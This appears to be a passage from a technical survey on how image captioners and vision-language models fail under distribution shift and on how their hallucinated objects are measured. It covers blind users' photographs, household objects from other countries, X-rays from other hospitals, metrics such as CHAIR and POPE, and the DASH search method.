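### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people used the phone app VizWiz to send photographs to sighted helpers, usually with a spoken question. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced VizWiz-Captions, a dataset of 39,181 of these photographs with five captions each.

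The VizWiz photographs differ from COCO's in subject and quality. About 63% contain text, and many show packages held up to the camera. For 9% of them, most of the crowd workers judged the quality too poor to recognise anything. Only 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words in the VizWiz captions are also among COCO's 3,000 most common.

Three captioners trained on COCO had CIDEr scores between 18.9 and 20.2 on the VizWiz-Captions photographs, and between 48.2 and 61.2 after training on VizWiz-Captions. The workers who wrote the VizWiz captions followed instructions much like COCO's, so differences in style probably explain less of this gap than they did with SBU, where the photographs' owners wrote the captions. Starting from a COCO-trained captioner did not consistently help, and two of the three did better when trained on VizWiz-Captions alone.

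Picture quality still affected scores after this training. The best captioner scored 65.8 on photographs that all five workers could describe and 42.7 on those that three or four workers had found too poor to describe.

All three captioners scored higher on photographs with text than on those without, although none could read it. Gurari and colleagues suspect this is because captions of packages follow a few simple patterns, such as "a box of … on …". If so, a captioner can score well by recognising a box on a counter while leaving out what the photographer wanted to know, such as what the box contains.

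Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, checked for that information directly. They selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs, each showing one product that sighted people could identify, and had four VLMs describe them. Researchers then read every caption and counted it as correct only if it had the right product, brand and variety. These are the percentages of correct captions:

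| Photograph | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| One problem | 82.8 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 48.3 |
| Several problems | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

The problems were mostly blur, bad framing and rotation. Blind people took the photographs in all three rows, and the right answer could be read from each one, so the comparison comes close to testing covariate shift alone. The best models could name nearly all the products in clear photographs but missed many in poor ones. The figures aren't error rates for blind people's photographs in general, because Garg and colleagues picked photographs with either no real fault or one that at least four of five workers had noticed. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

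In some wrong captions, the model filled in missing details with a plausible product. Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of such tools. One was told that green beans were "spark plugs", and another that canned pears were "peaches", in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Someone about to cook would probably reject the "spark plugs" description, but couldn't tell a can of peaches from a can of pears by touch. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked such captions with a sighted person.

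A more accurate captioner can make this problem harder to notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. Its descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older Microsoft captioner in the team's previous study. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something invented, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

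The two results are compatible, because a general description can leave out small print that users often ask about in follow-up questions. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind people noticed only about half of an object detector's errors, and found wrong answers from VLMs plausible more often than sighted people did. User ratings and complaints will therefore miss many errors, so developers need sighted people to check a sample of captions against the photographs.

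### Household objects in other countries

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street. This collection has photographs of everyday objects from 264 homes in 54 countries, along with each household's income. A system was counted as correct if any of its first five guesses matched the object's label.

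The six systems identified objects about 10% less accurately in households with incomes below $50 a month than in those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for objects in the United States than for objects in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food, such as cheese, bread or turmeric. For soap in a British home, the guesses included a sink, a tap and a soap dispenser. The British bathroom provided a clue, and that clue is missing in homes where people keep soap or toothbrushes somewhere else.

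DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. First, COCO, ImageNet and Open Images contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to the populations of those places. Second, the makers of such datasets usually use English words to search for pictures. A Flickr search for "wedding" returns pictures that look different from those returned by a search for the Hindi word, so an English search misses many Indian weddings even if Flickr has plenty of pictures of them.

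A captioner that does not recognise an object may describe it vaguely or name the wrong object. For the Nepalese soap, "an object on a shelf" is vague but true, whereas "cheese" is false and substitutes something more common in the captioner's corpus. The substitute need not be Western, although it often will be if most of the corpus comes from Western countries. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two errors, but a developer can do so by sorting the wrong captions into vague ones, ones that name the usual Western counterpart, and ones that name something else.

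The labels can also cause scoring errors. Dollar Street groups objects by their function, so "refrigerators" includes pots that keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a straw mat labelled "bed" and adds a second label with the object's ordinary name. Strict scoring against the original label would mark "straw mat" wrong and "bed" right, which rewards the captioner for substituting the more common object. DeVries and colleagues had people look at the photograph when judging whether each guess matched the label, which may have prevented some of these errors. But all the judges lived in the United States, and some of the measured gap could still come from labels like these.

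Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, tested newer models on plausible substitutions. Their benchmark, M²CQA, has 9,990 items with pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each picture comes with one true statement and two false ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements substitute a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The model labels each statement separately as true or false.

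The main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate:

CFHR = (A_true − A_all) / A_true

A_true is the share of pictures for which the model accepts the true statement, and A_all is the share for which it also rejects both false ones. If a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 pictures and also rejects both false statements for 72 of them, its CFHR is 20%. CFHR leaves out pictures for which the model rejected the true statement, since the model may have failed to recognize the object.

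Mousi and colleagues ran the test in English, Modern Standard Arabic, and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects. The table gives percentages for English and the average of the two dialects:

| Model | English: true statement accepted | English: CFHR | Dialects: true statement accepted | Dialects: CFHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 | 10 | 88 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94 | 19 | 93 | 32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94 | 12 | 71 | 15 |
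| AIN | 93 | 14 | 97 | 79 |

AIN, a model with extra training in Arabic, accepted nearly every true statement in the dialects, but it usually accepted a false one too. It got all three statements right for only about 20% of the pictures. Fanar-Oryx, which also had extra Arabic training, had a low CFHR in the dialects partly because it rejected many true statements.

The pictures were the same in every language, so the increase from English to the dialects comes from the language of the statements, which were machine-translated. The English results are more relevant to unfamiliar pictures. In English, models that can identify a local object or scene still accept a plausible wrong name for it in 10–19% of cases. But M²CQA has no matching set of Western pictures, so we can't tell whether that rate is higher for this region. Many of the false statements also don't replace the local item with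 a Western one. For example, one picture of Ramadan lanterns has false statements about Diwali as well as Christmas.

GPT-4.1 wrote the statements. Human annotators checked 15% of the items and agreed with each other only about 78% of the time on whether a statement was correct. Some judgments counted as errors may therefore be correct. Mousi and colleagues also leave open whether the results carry over to captioning.

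Models often did worse when asked to give reasons before the answer. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B identified star anise in a dish, then rejected the true statement on the grounds that the spice was not typical of Middle Eastern cooking. Fanar-Oryx's CFHR in the dialects was 39% when it reasoned first and 11% when it answered first. Gemma-3-27B's rate, however, was lower when it reasoned first (24% compared with 31%).

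### X-rays from other hospitals

Developers often train medical report generators on reports from one hospital. The best-known study of how models perform at other hospitals used classifiers rather than report generators. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University's network.

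The AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Much of the network's score on the combined test came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where recognising the hospital could not help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score in Indiana was no worse than these, so the combined test had overstated how well it read X-rays, and it had not become worse at reading them in Indiana.

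Another network could correctly identify the hospital for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to indicate left or right, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. Networks could also distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards, which used scanners from another manufacturer.

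To test whether differences in prevalence encourage networks to use such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
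| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, scores rose at the training hospitals and seemed to fall in Indiana. The gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is clear, but the fall in Indiana could be chance, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

A report generator that learns the same shortcut will have a different prior probability of pneumonia for each hospital. Suppose a shadow is five times as likely with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has about a 72% probability of pneumonia, while at Indiana's rate of 1.0% the probability is about 5%. A generator that mistakes an Indiana X-ray with this shadow for one from Mount Sinai would report pneumonia in a patient who probably doesn't have it. Concept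 shift may add to the problem, since Mount Sinai X-rays were also labeled as pneumonia when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that classifiers did poorly on other hospitals' datasets, and that the pairing of training and test datasets affected performance more than the network's design did. One classifier, trained on NIH X-rays, had a sensitivity of 0.001 on X-rays from another hospital, so it missed almost every positive case. AUC fell much less than F1, a score that depends on the cut-off between "present" and "absent". This suggests that the classifiers could often still rank patients but that their cut-offs did not suit the new hospital, and adjusting a cut-off is much easier than retraining a network.

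Recent tests of report generators disagree about how large the loss is:

- *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) tested three public generators on 1,300 X-rays from eight US states. Scores for matching the wording of the radiologists' reports fell by 3 to 15 points, but scores for assigning findings to the right organ category rose by 3 to 4 points.
- *CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports a moderate drop in wording scores on X-rays from 79 medical sites that its generator had not trained on, while measures of clinical content stayed fairly stable.
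- *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested generators on patients from a hospital in Dalian, China. CheXbert F1, which compares the findings in generated and human reports on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.10 for every version.

The Dalian test had only 22 examinations, and 21 of them showed abnormalities of the pleura or chest cavity, so the result could differ considerably in another sample. Still, a score below 0.10 is a reason not to assume that stable results at American hospitals will hold in other countries.

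Scores based on wording are a poor guide to how well a generator works across hospitals, because hospitals write reports differently. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) found that training that improved scores on two large American datasets often lowered them on IU X-Ray, a smaller dataset whose reports are written in a different style. A generator can score lower because of style and still report the right findings.

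Radiologists can judge the findings directly. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists assessed 135 generated reports on clinical cases. They found 60.7% completely correct, 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions, and 4.4% completely wrong. Comparing such ratings between a hospital in the training data and a new one would measure the loss in accuracy better than either kind of automatic score.

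### Do larger and more varied corpora close the gaps?

Newer models appear to have closed most of the gap for common objects in clear photographs. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98.5% of the products in blind people's clear photographs, while captioners trained on COCO in 2020 did badly on photographs from the same source. The comparison is loose, because the newer models also have better designs and can read text.

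Evidence from X-rays suggests the same conclusion. *CliQ-RRG* compares generators trained on MIMIC-CXR and on the much smaller IU X-Ray. On the 79 new sites, the generator trained on MIMIC-CXR had a CheXbert F1 of 0.581, and the one trained on IU X-Ray had 0.502. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained on two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on only one of them had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

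A larger training set doesn't help much if the extra pictures come from the same kinds of source. All four VLMs in Garg and colleagues' study lost at least 20 percentage points on poor-quality photographs, and the researchers suspect that the training pictures were mostly sharp. They also cite research that found VLMs fail to recognise objects mainly because those objects are rare in the training data. A web corpus can grow tenfold and still have very few blurred photographs of medicine packets, because people seldom publish them.

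Adding data from the right region isn't always enough. AIN still accepted false statements in Arabic despite its extra Arabic training. Larger models did better on M²CQA, but in the Gemma-3 family the improvement levelled off at medium size.

Training on more varied sources can also introduce shortcuts. Zech and colleagues compared five training sets of the same size, all drawn from the same two hospitals. Models scored similarly at the training hospitals and in Indiana only when trained on the balanced set, in which disease was about equally common at both hospitals. A developer who combines X-rays from several hospitals can therefore balance each disease across them in the same way, and keep at least one hospital out of training for the final test.

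## Scoring captions for things that are not in the picture

Scores based on wording can also be too high, since a caption can match the reference closely and still name something that isn't in the picture. Suppose the reference caption is "a man is carrying a white towel along the beach", and a captioner writes "a man is carrying a white surfboard along the beach". Nine of its ten words match the reference, and so do seven of its nine pairs of neighbouring words. The accurate caption "someone walks by the sea with a towel" matches on only three of its eight words. CIDEr reduces the problem by giving unusual words more weight, but it still gave the higher score to the caption with the non-existent bench.

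A metric that detects when captions mention objects missing from the picture needs a record of what each picture contains. This record can come from human labels, reference captions or another model, and errors and gaps in the record cause many of the metric's failures.

### The limits of CHAIR

CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 object categories, so a caption can mention a lamp, a window or a dolphin that isn't in the picture without affecting the score. CHAIR also ignores any word that isn't on its fixed list of synonyms. This matters more for VLMs than it did for captioners trained on COCO, which mostly used COCO's vocabulary.

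Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on 20 COCO pictures they had re-annotated by hand. They compared CHAIR with a version in which GPT-4 picked out the objects in each caption and matched them to the annotations. The table gives the percentage of invented objects that each version detected, after a deduction for false alarms.

| Captions from | CHAIR | Version with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 11.1 | 88.9 |
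| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4V | 5.9 | 82.4 |

Captions for twenty pictures contain few invented objects, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences are very large. GPT-4V's captions also went from the most faithful of the three under CHAIR to the least faithful under the version with GPT-4.

Gaps in the annotations cause the opposite error. If COCO's annotators overlooked a person in the background and none of the human captions mentions one, CHAIR counts a correct mention of a person as a hallucination.

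CHAIR also depends on the length of the caption. For a picture of a living room, one captioner might write "a dog lies on a couch" and another "a dog lies on a couch with a book and a remote, near a chair, a cup, a potted plant and a clock". If everything but the clock is in the picture, the short caption scores 0% on both versions of CHAIR. The long one has a CHAIRi of 12.5% and counts as a hallucinated caption for CHAIRs, although it correctly names five more objects.

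Captions that mention more objects have a much higher CHAIRs score even if the error rate per object stays the same. If 5% of mentioned objects are absent from the image and the errors are independent, about 10% of captions with two objects contain an error, compared with 46% of captions with twelve.

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave several VLMs two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

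| Model | Average length, short caption | CHAIRs (%) | Average length, brief description | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4 | 98.5 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7 | 90.7 | 62.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5 | 116.2 | 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 3.4 |

With the second instruction, LLaVA's CHAIRs almost doubled. Its CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the extra objects were wrong more often than the others. This may be because a captioner names the obvious things first, or because the picture has less influence later in the text.

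A developer can therefore lower CHAIRs by shortening the captions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) gives this as a reason to compare recall as well, which is the share of the objects in the picture that the captions mention. The paper tests methods that adjust a model while it generates text. On Qwen-VL-Chat, a method called SPIN cut CHAIRs from 46.6% to 31.0%, but it also cut recall from 75.6% to 72.4%. The paper's own method cut CHAIRs only to 40.8% but raised recall to 77.4%. Some of SPIN's larger reduction may therefore come from naming fewer objects.

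### Asking about one object at a time

To avoid the problems with length and synonyms, Li and colleagues replaced captions with yes-or-no questions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), works like this on COCO:

1. Choose 500 pictures, each with at least three labelled objects.
2. For each picture, ask about three of the labelled objects, for example "Is there a chair in the image?"
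3. Ask the same question about three objects that the labels don't include.
4. Compare the answers with the labels.

The third step has three settings. In the *random* setting, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the *popular* setting, they are the objects missing from the picture that are most frequent in the dataset. In the *adversarial* setting, they are the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a picture of a table with a bowl and a cup on it, the three settings might produce questions about a zebra, a person and a chair, respectively.

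Each setting has 3,000 questions, half of which should get a "yes". POPE's main score is F1, a kind of average of precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). F1 can make a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything look better than it is. In the random setting, LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of the questions and was right 54% of the time, but its F1 was 68.7%, compared with 66.7% for a model that always answers "yes".

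Later models are much better at telling absent objects from present ones. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives the counts for 17 open models, which on average falsely answered "yes" to 2.8% of the questions about random absent objects, 9.1% of those about popular ones and 14.7% of those about adversarial ones. The rates rose in that order for every model. The questions about labelled objects are identical in all three settings, so the gap must come from the choice of absent objects.

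The rise from random to popular suggests that models are biased toward objects that are common in general, and the further rise to adversarial suggests that they are also biased toward objects that usually appear with the others in the scene. But the settings don't fully separate these two causes. POPE ranks adversarial objects by how often they occur with the objects present and, unlike PMI, doesn't correct for how common they are overall, so common objects rank highly in both settings. An absent object that suits the scene may also look like something in it, as with Khayatan and colleagues' questions.

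Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in free captions. For each of four VLMs, between 42% and 55% of invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. If the errors had been spread evenly over COCO's 80 kinds of object, the figure would have been 12.5%.

POPE results are more useful when each setting is examined separately, because an average can hide a decline in one of them. When Jana and colleagues applied a method called VDD-None to LLaVA-1.5, overall F1 rose from 83.6% to 85.6%, but accuracy in the adversarial setting fell from 83.6% to 79.1%. The share of the model's captions that mentioned an absent object also rose, from 47.8% to 56.8%. A developer relying on overall F1 would have chosen a method that made the captions worse.

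### Errors in POPE's labels

Neuhaus and Hein checked how much of this depends on COCO's labels. Two people looked at all 500 pictures again and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. These are the percentages of questions whose original label was wrong or unclear:

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random | 0.3 | 1.3 |
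| Absent, popular | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most false "present" labels were on pictures of something similar, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The false "absent" labels usually involved things hard to see, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases included teddy bears, which some of COCO's annotators had counted as bears.

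Errors in the "absent" labels are more common for popular and adversarial objects, because an object that usually appears in a scene is more likely to be there even if the annotators missed it. These errors inflate the gap between the settings. Ovis2-4B had the highest F1 on the corrected labels. With the original labels, it gave a false "yes" to 1.6% of the random questions and an average of 7.8% of the popular and adversarial ones. With the corrected labels, the rates were 3.0% and 6.7%. The gap shrank from 6.2 to 3.7 percentage points, so label errors account for only part of it.

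The models' ranking changed more than the gap did. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model had lost points for answering "no" when an object was wrongly labeled as present. Its recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4% after the correction.

Label errors also affected the evaluation of *SpecLook* (2026), a method that decides whether a model needs a closer look at a picture before answering. Under POPE's labels, 234 of the answers it released after a single look were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. The method released these answers because they seemed reliable, so label errors are probably more common among them than among answers marked wrong in general. Still, a developer who tried to eliminate all 234 would have spent much of the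 effort training the model to reproduce COCO's labeling errors.

The correction covers only the COCO pictures. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version of POPE with 27,000 questions, two thirds of them about pictures from the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets. The COCO questions are also becoming too easy, since many models get over 90% of both kinds right with the corrected labels. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests such as DASH-B, which has harder questions about absent objects.

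Like other yes-or-no tests, POPE also names the object for the model, so it can't replace a test of what a captioner actually writes.

### Free descriptions and open vocabularies

Scoring a free description involves finding the things it mentions, then checking whether each is in the picture. Metrics differ mainly in how they match the caption's words to the record of what is in the picture.

Junyang Wang and colleagues released AMBER in 2023. It uses human annotations of each picture, including a list of absent objects that a model might be expected to invent. A program extracts the nouns from a model's description, keeps those on AMBER's object list, and compares them with the annotations. This gives a rate of invented objects and a coverage score, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Separate yes-or-no questions test attributes and relations. The method costs little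 to run because the scoring needs no language model, but Qiu and colleagues point out that its list can't include every object a model might invent, so some invented objects may not be counted.

ALOHa, by Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), removes the fixed list. A language model extracts the objects from the caption, and the record comes from reference captions and an object detector. ALOHa then pairs each object in the caption with its best match in the record, based on how similar the words are in meaning. A low similarity suggests an invented object. This lets "sofa" match "couch", but "fork" and "spoon" are also similar in meaning, so a false "fork" may score fairly well if the record has a spoon. ALOHa also came with a human-labelled set of captions for testing such metrics. The set has only 490 captions, averaging about 14 words, according to the benchmark comparison in *DetailVerifyBench*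 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Good results on such short captions are weak evidence that a metric will work on descriptions of 200 words.

OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses synthetic pictures to cover a wider range of objects. A language model writes varied captions, an image generator draws them, and the captioner under test describes the results. Another language model then checks each object in the new description against the original caption. Nobody has to label photographs, but the original caption is an imperfect record of the picture. If the generator leaves out a requested candlestick, a captioner that invents one gets credit for it, and a correct mention of an object the generator added may count as an error.

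VALOR-EVAL, the framework that Qiu and colleagues used to improve CHAIR, gives a language model more of the work. It also scores attributes, such as colours, and relations, such as which of two things is on the left. Two annotators prepared 211 pictures. GPT-4 extracts the features that a description mentions and matches them to the annotations, and two scores follow:

faithfulness = features that match the annotations / features in the description

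coverage = annotated features that the description includes / annotated features

A vaguer match counts only for faithfulness. If a woman wears a red dress, "red clothes" is faithful but doesn't cover the dress.

Qiu and colleagues compared these scores with human scores on InstructBLIP's descriptions. For objects, the correlation was 0.91 for faithfulness and 0.89 for coverage, where 1 is perfect. For positions, where descriptions tend to be longer, the figures were 0.78 and 0.86. The agreement is good, but it was measured on a single, older model and could be worse on the long captions of newer ones. GPT-4 receives only text, so it can't detect what an annotator overlooked, and its own tendencies can affect the matching.

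### Judges that share the captioner's bias

A metric can avoid annotations altogether if the judge looks at the picture. CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with CLIP:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the caption and the picture. It needs no reference captions, and it correlates with human ratings better than CIDEr does. But it gives one number for the whole caption, so it doesn't show which word is false, and a single wrong noun may hardly change the score. The usual versions of CLIP also accept only 77 tokens, so the end of a long description doesn't affect the score.

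CLIP may also score the false caption higher. Suppose the towel caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the beach picture and the surfboard caption has 0.32. The scores are then 0.75 and 0.80. Such a result is plausible if surfboards often appear on beaches in CLIP's training data. Qu and Xie's experiments give some reason to expect it, because CLIP did worse on uncommon pairs of things.

A judge is most likely to approve objects that are not in the picture when it has learned the same associations as the captioner. In Ren and colleagues' test, for example, LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder shared most of the model's false detections, so a judge based on that encoder would have approved most of the absent objects.

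A judge that misses mentions of absent objects makes a captioner look better than it is. If 10 in 100 captions name an absent object, a judge that detects 80% of such errors will report eight, while one that detects only 15% will report one or two. Checking whether the judge agrees with people on ordinary captions won't reveal the difference, because most of those captions contain the usual objects and the judge is right about them. A developer can find the missed errors by having people review captions the judge approved, especially those for pictures that lack a usual object.

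### Testing the detectors

Many developers now use a VLM as the judge, since it can check a caption against the picture and mark the wrong words. Several recent benchmarks test how well VLMs do this. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected captions from a range of VLMs and had people label which segments were wrong and in what way. The range matters because a detector may work well on one captioner's errors and badly on another's. The 2026 version of *HalDec-Bench* reports that even state-of-the-art VLMs can miss subtle errors.

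For *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 pictures of natural scenes, computer screens, charts, film frames and posters in captions averaging over 200 words. Annotators corrected only the factual errors, so their changes marked which words were wrong. Errors appeared in 90% of the poster captions and 26% of the natural scene captions.

Wang and colleagues then made a second set by having Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 tried to find the errors without seeing the picture. The researchers removed the errors it found, because a detector could catch those from the text alone, and repeated the process.

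Detectors had to copy out each caption and mark the wrong words. The scores below are F1 over individual tokens, where 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Real errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The detectors missed most of the real errors. They were strong models in early 2026, though the leading developers have since released newer ones. In one example, a caption mentioned the Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where it usually is, but the icon wasn't there. Most of the detectors missed the error. They have the same fault that leads captioning models to mention absent objects.

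The detectors found inserted errors much more easily than real ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to real errors being more closely tied to the rest of the text. Another likely reason is that a strong captioner gets the easy details right, so its remaining errors concern things that other models also have trouble seeing. Gemini 3 Pro was checking its own captions, but most other detectors did no better, so shared difficulty seems a better explanation than bias towards its own output. The format may also have lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.6 found few errors of either kind, possibly because it had trouble with the marking task.

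The detectors ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. Inserted errors are therefore useful for choosing between detectors, but not for estimating how many real errors the chosen detector will catch.

Benchmarks built from one model's captions also go out of date when that model does. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked people to write the errors instead. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 1,600 human-written responses and 18,400 from five VLMs, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of the human responses from scratch, and the other 1,200 are corrected machine translations of those. Three annotators marked each response for invented things, wrong descriptions, misread text and miscounts.

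The annotators agreed more often about the human-written errors than about the models' errors. Testing on human-written responses also led to much the same choice of detector as testing on model responses. Mickus and colleagues tested ten VLMs as judges, and the judges' scores on human-written responses correlated at 0.71 to 0.92 with their scores on each of the five models' responses. Scores on different models' responses correlated about as highly with each other.

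The scores were modest. Gemma 3 27B had to choose one of six labels for each response, including "no error", and an answer counted as right if any annotator had chosen the same label. Across all languages, it was right about 66% of the time on human-written responses and between 46% and 57% of the time on model-written ones. As with inserted errors, the human-written responses seem easier to judge.

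Mickus and colleagues also adapted HalluShift++, which uses a model's internal activity to detect errors. Its F1 was only about 0.2, mainly because it raised too many false alarms. The detector used activity from LLaVA-NeXT. Adjusting its threshold on LLaVA-NeXT's responses made the detector worse on responses from every source, while adjusting the threshold on responses from people or any of the other models made the detector better. A developer who tunes a detector should therefore include text that didn't come from the model whose activity it uses.

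### What a low score leaves untested

CHAIR and POPE test only whether objects are present, so a caption that puts the right objects in the wrong places can pass both. In *DetailVerifyBench*, position was the most common kind of real error in film frames and posters, and misread text was the most common in screens and charts. AMBER and VALOR-EVAL cover some of these errors, but a score for one kind of error doesn't measure the others.

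None of the error rates counts what a caption leaves out, so ranking models by hallucination alone can favor uninformative ones. A captioner that writes "a photograph" for every picture never names an absent object. Real models show a milder form of this tradeoff. Among the ten VLMs that Qiu and colleagues tested, Emu2 had the highest faithfulness (94.2% of the objects it mentioned were really there) but the lowest coverage (it mentioned only 14.1% of the annotated objects). GPT-4V had the highest coverage, 38.8%, and the lowest faithfulness, 61.6%.

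Reporting coverage next to the error rate shows this trade-off, but a caption with high coverage isn't necessarily useful. Qiu and colleagues' annotators listed everything in the picture, including the background, and each object counted equally. Few people want a caption that mentions everything, and a model could raise its coverage by listing furniture while leaving out what its user needs.

A developer who knows what the captions are for can score those details separately. For photographs of food packages, these details might include the product, the flavour and any allergen warning. "A can on a counter" would then have an error rate of zero but also a coverage of zero, because it includes none of them and wouldn't help someone with a peach allergy avoid the product.

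## Searching for groups of pictures that cause the same error

A benchmark's error rate may also hide which kinds of picture cause the errors. Suppose a model reports a leopard in every picture of beads, and one picture in 1,000 shows beads. A benchmark with 500 pictures, the number in POPE, has a 61% chance of containing no beads at all. If it contains one picture of beads, the single wrong answer looks like an isolated mistake. POPE would miss even that error, because its questions cover only COCO's 80 kinds of object, which don't include leopards.

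Finding such a group takes a much larger collection of pictures and a way to sort the errors.

### How DASH works

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, built an automatic search for pictures in which a VLM reports an absent object. The VLM has to answer a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" The search has five steps for each object:

1. **Write queries.** A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, writes 50 short descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't include it. For a hummingbird, this could be a garden full of red flowers.
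2. **Explore.** For each query, CLIP finds the 20 closest pictures in ReLAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images.
3. **Filter.** An object detector looks for the object, and the program discards any picture where the detector's confidence is above 0.1. It also discards pictures for which the VLM correctly answers "No".
4. **Find similar pictures.** For each picture that is left, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, skips near-duplicates and applies both filters again.
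5. **Cluster.** The program merges groups of pictures that resemble each other.

There are two variants. DASH-LLM uses the written descriptions as queries. DASH-OPT replaces each description with a generated picture designed to mislead the particular VLM. An image generator draws the description, and an optimiser then adjusts the generator's input C over 25 steps to minimise

L_vlm(C) + L_det(C)

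L_vlm(C) = −log p_vlm("Yes" | q(C), question)

L_det(C) = −log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

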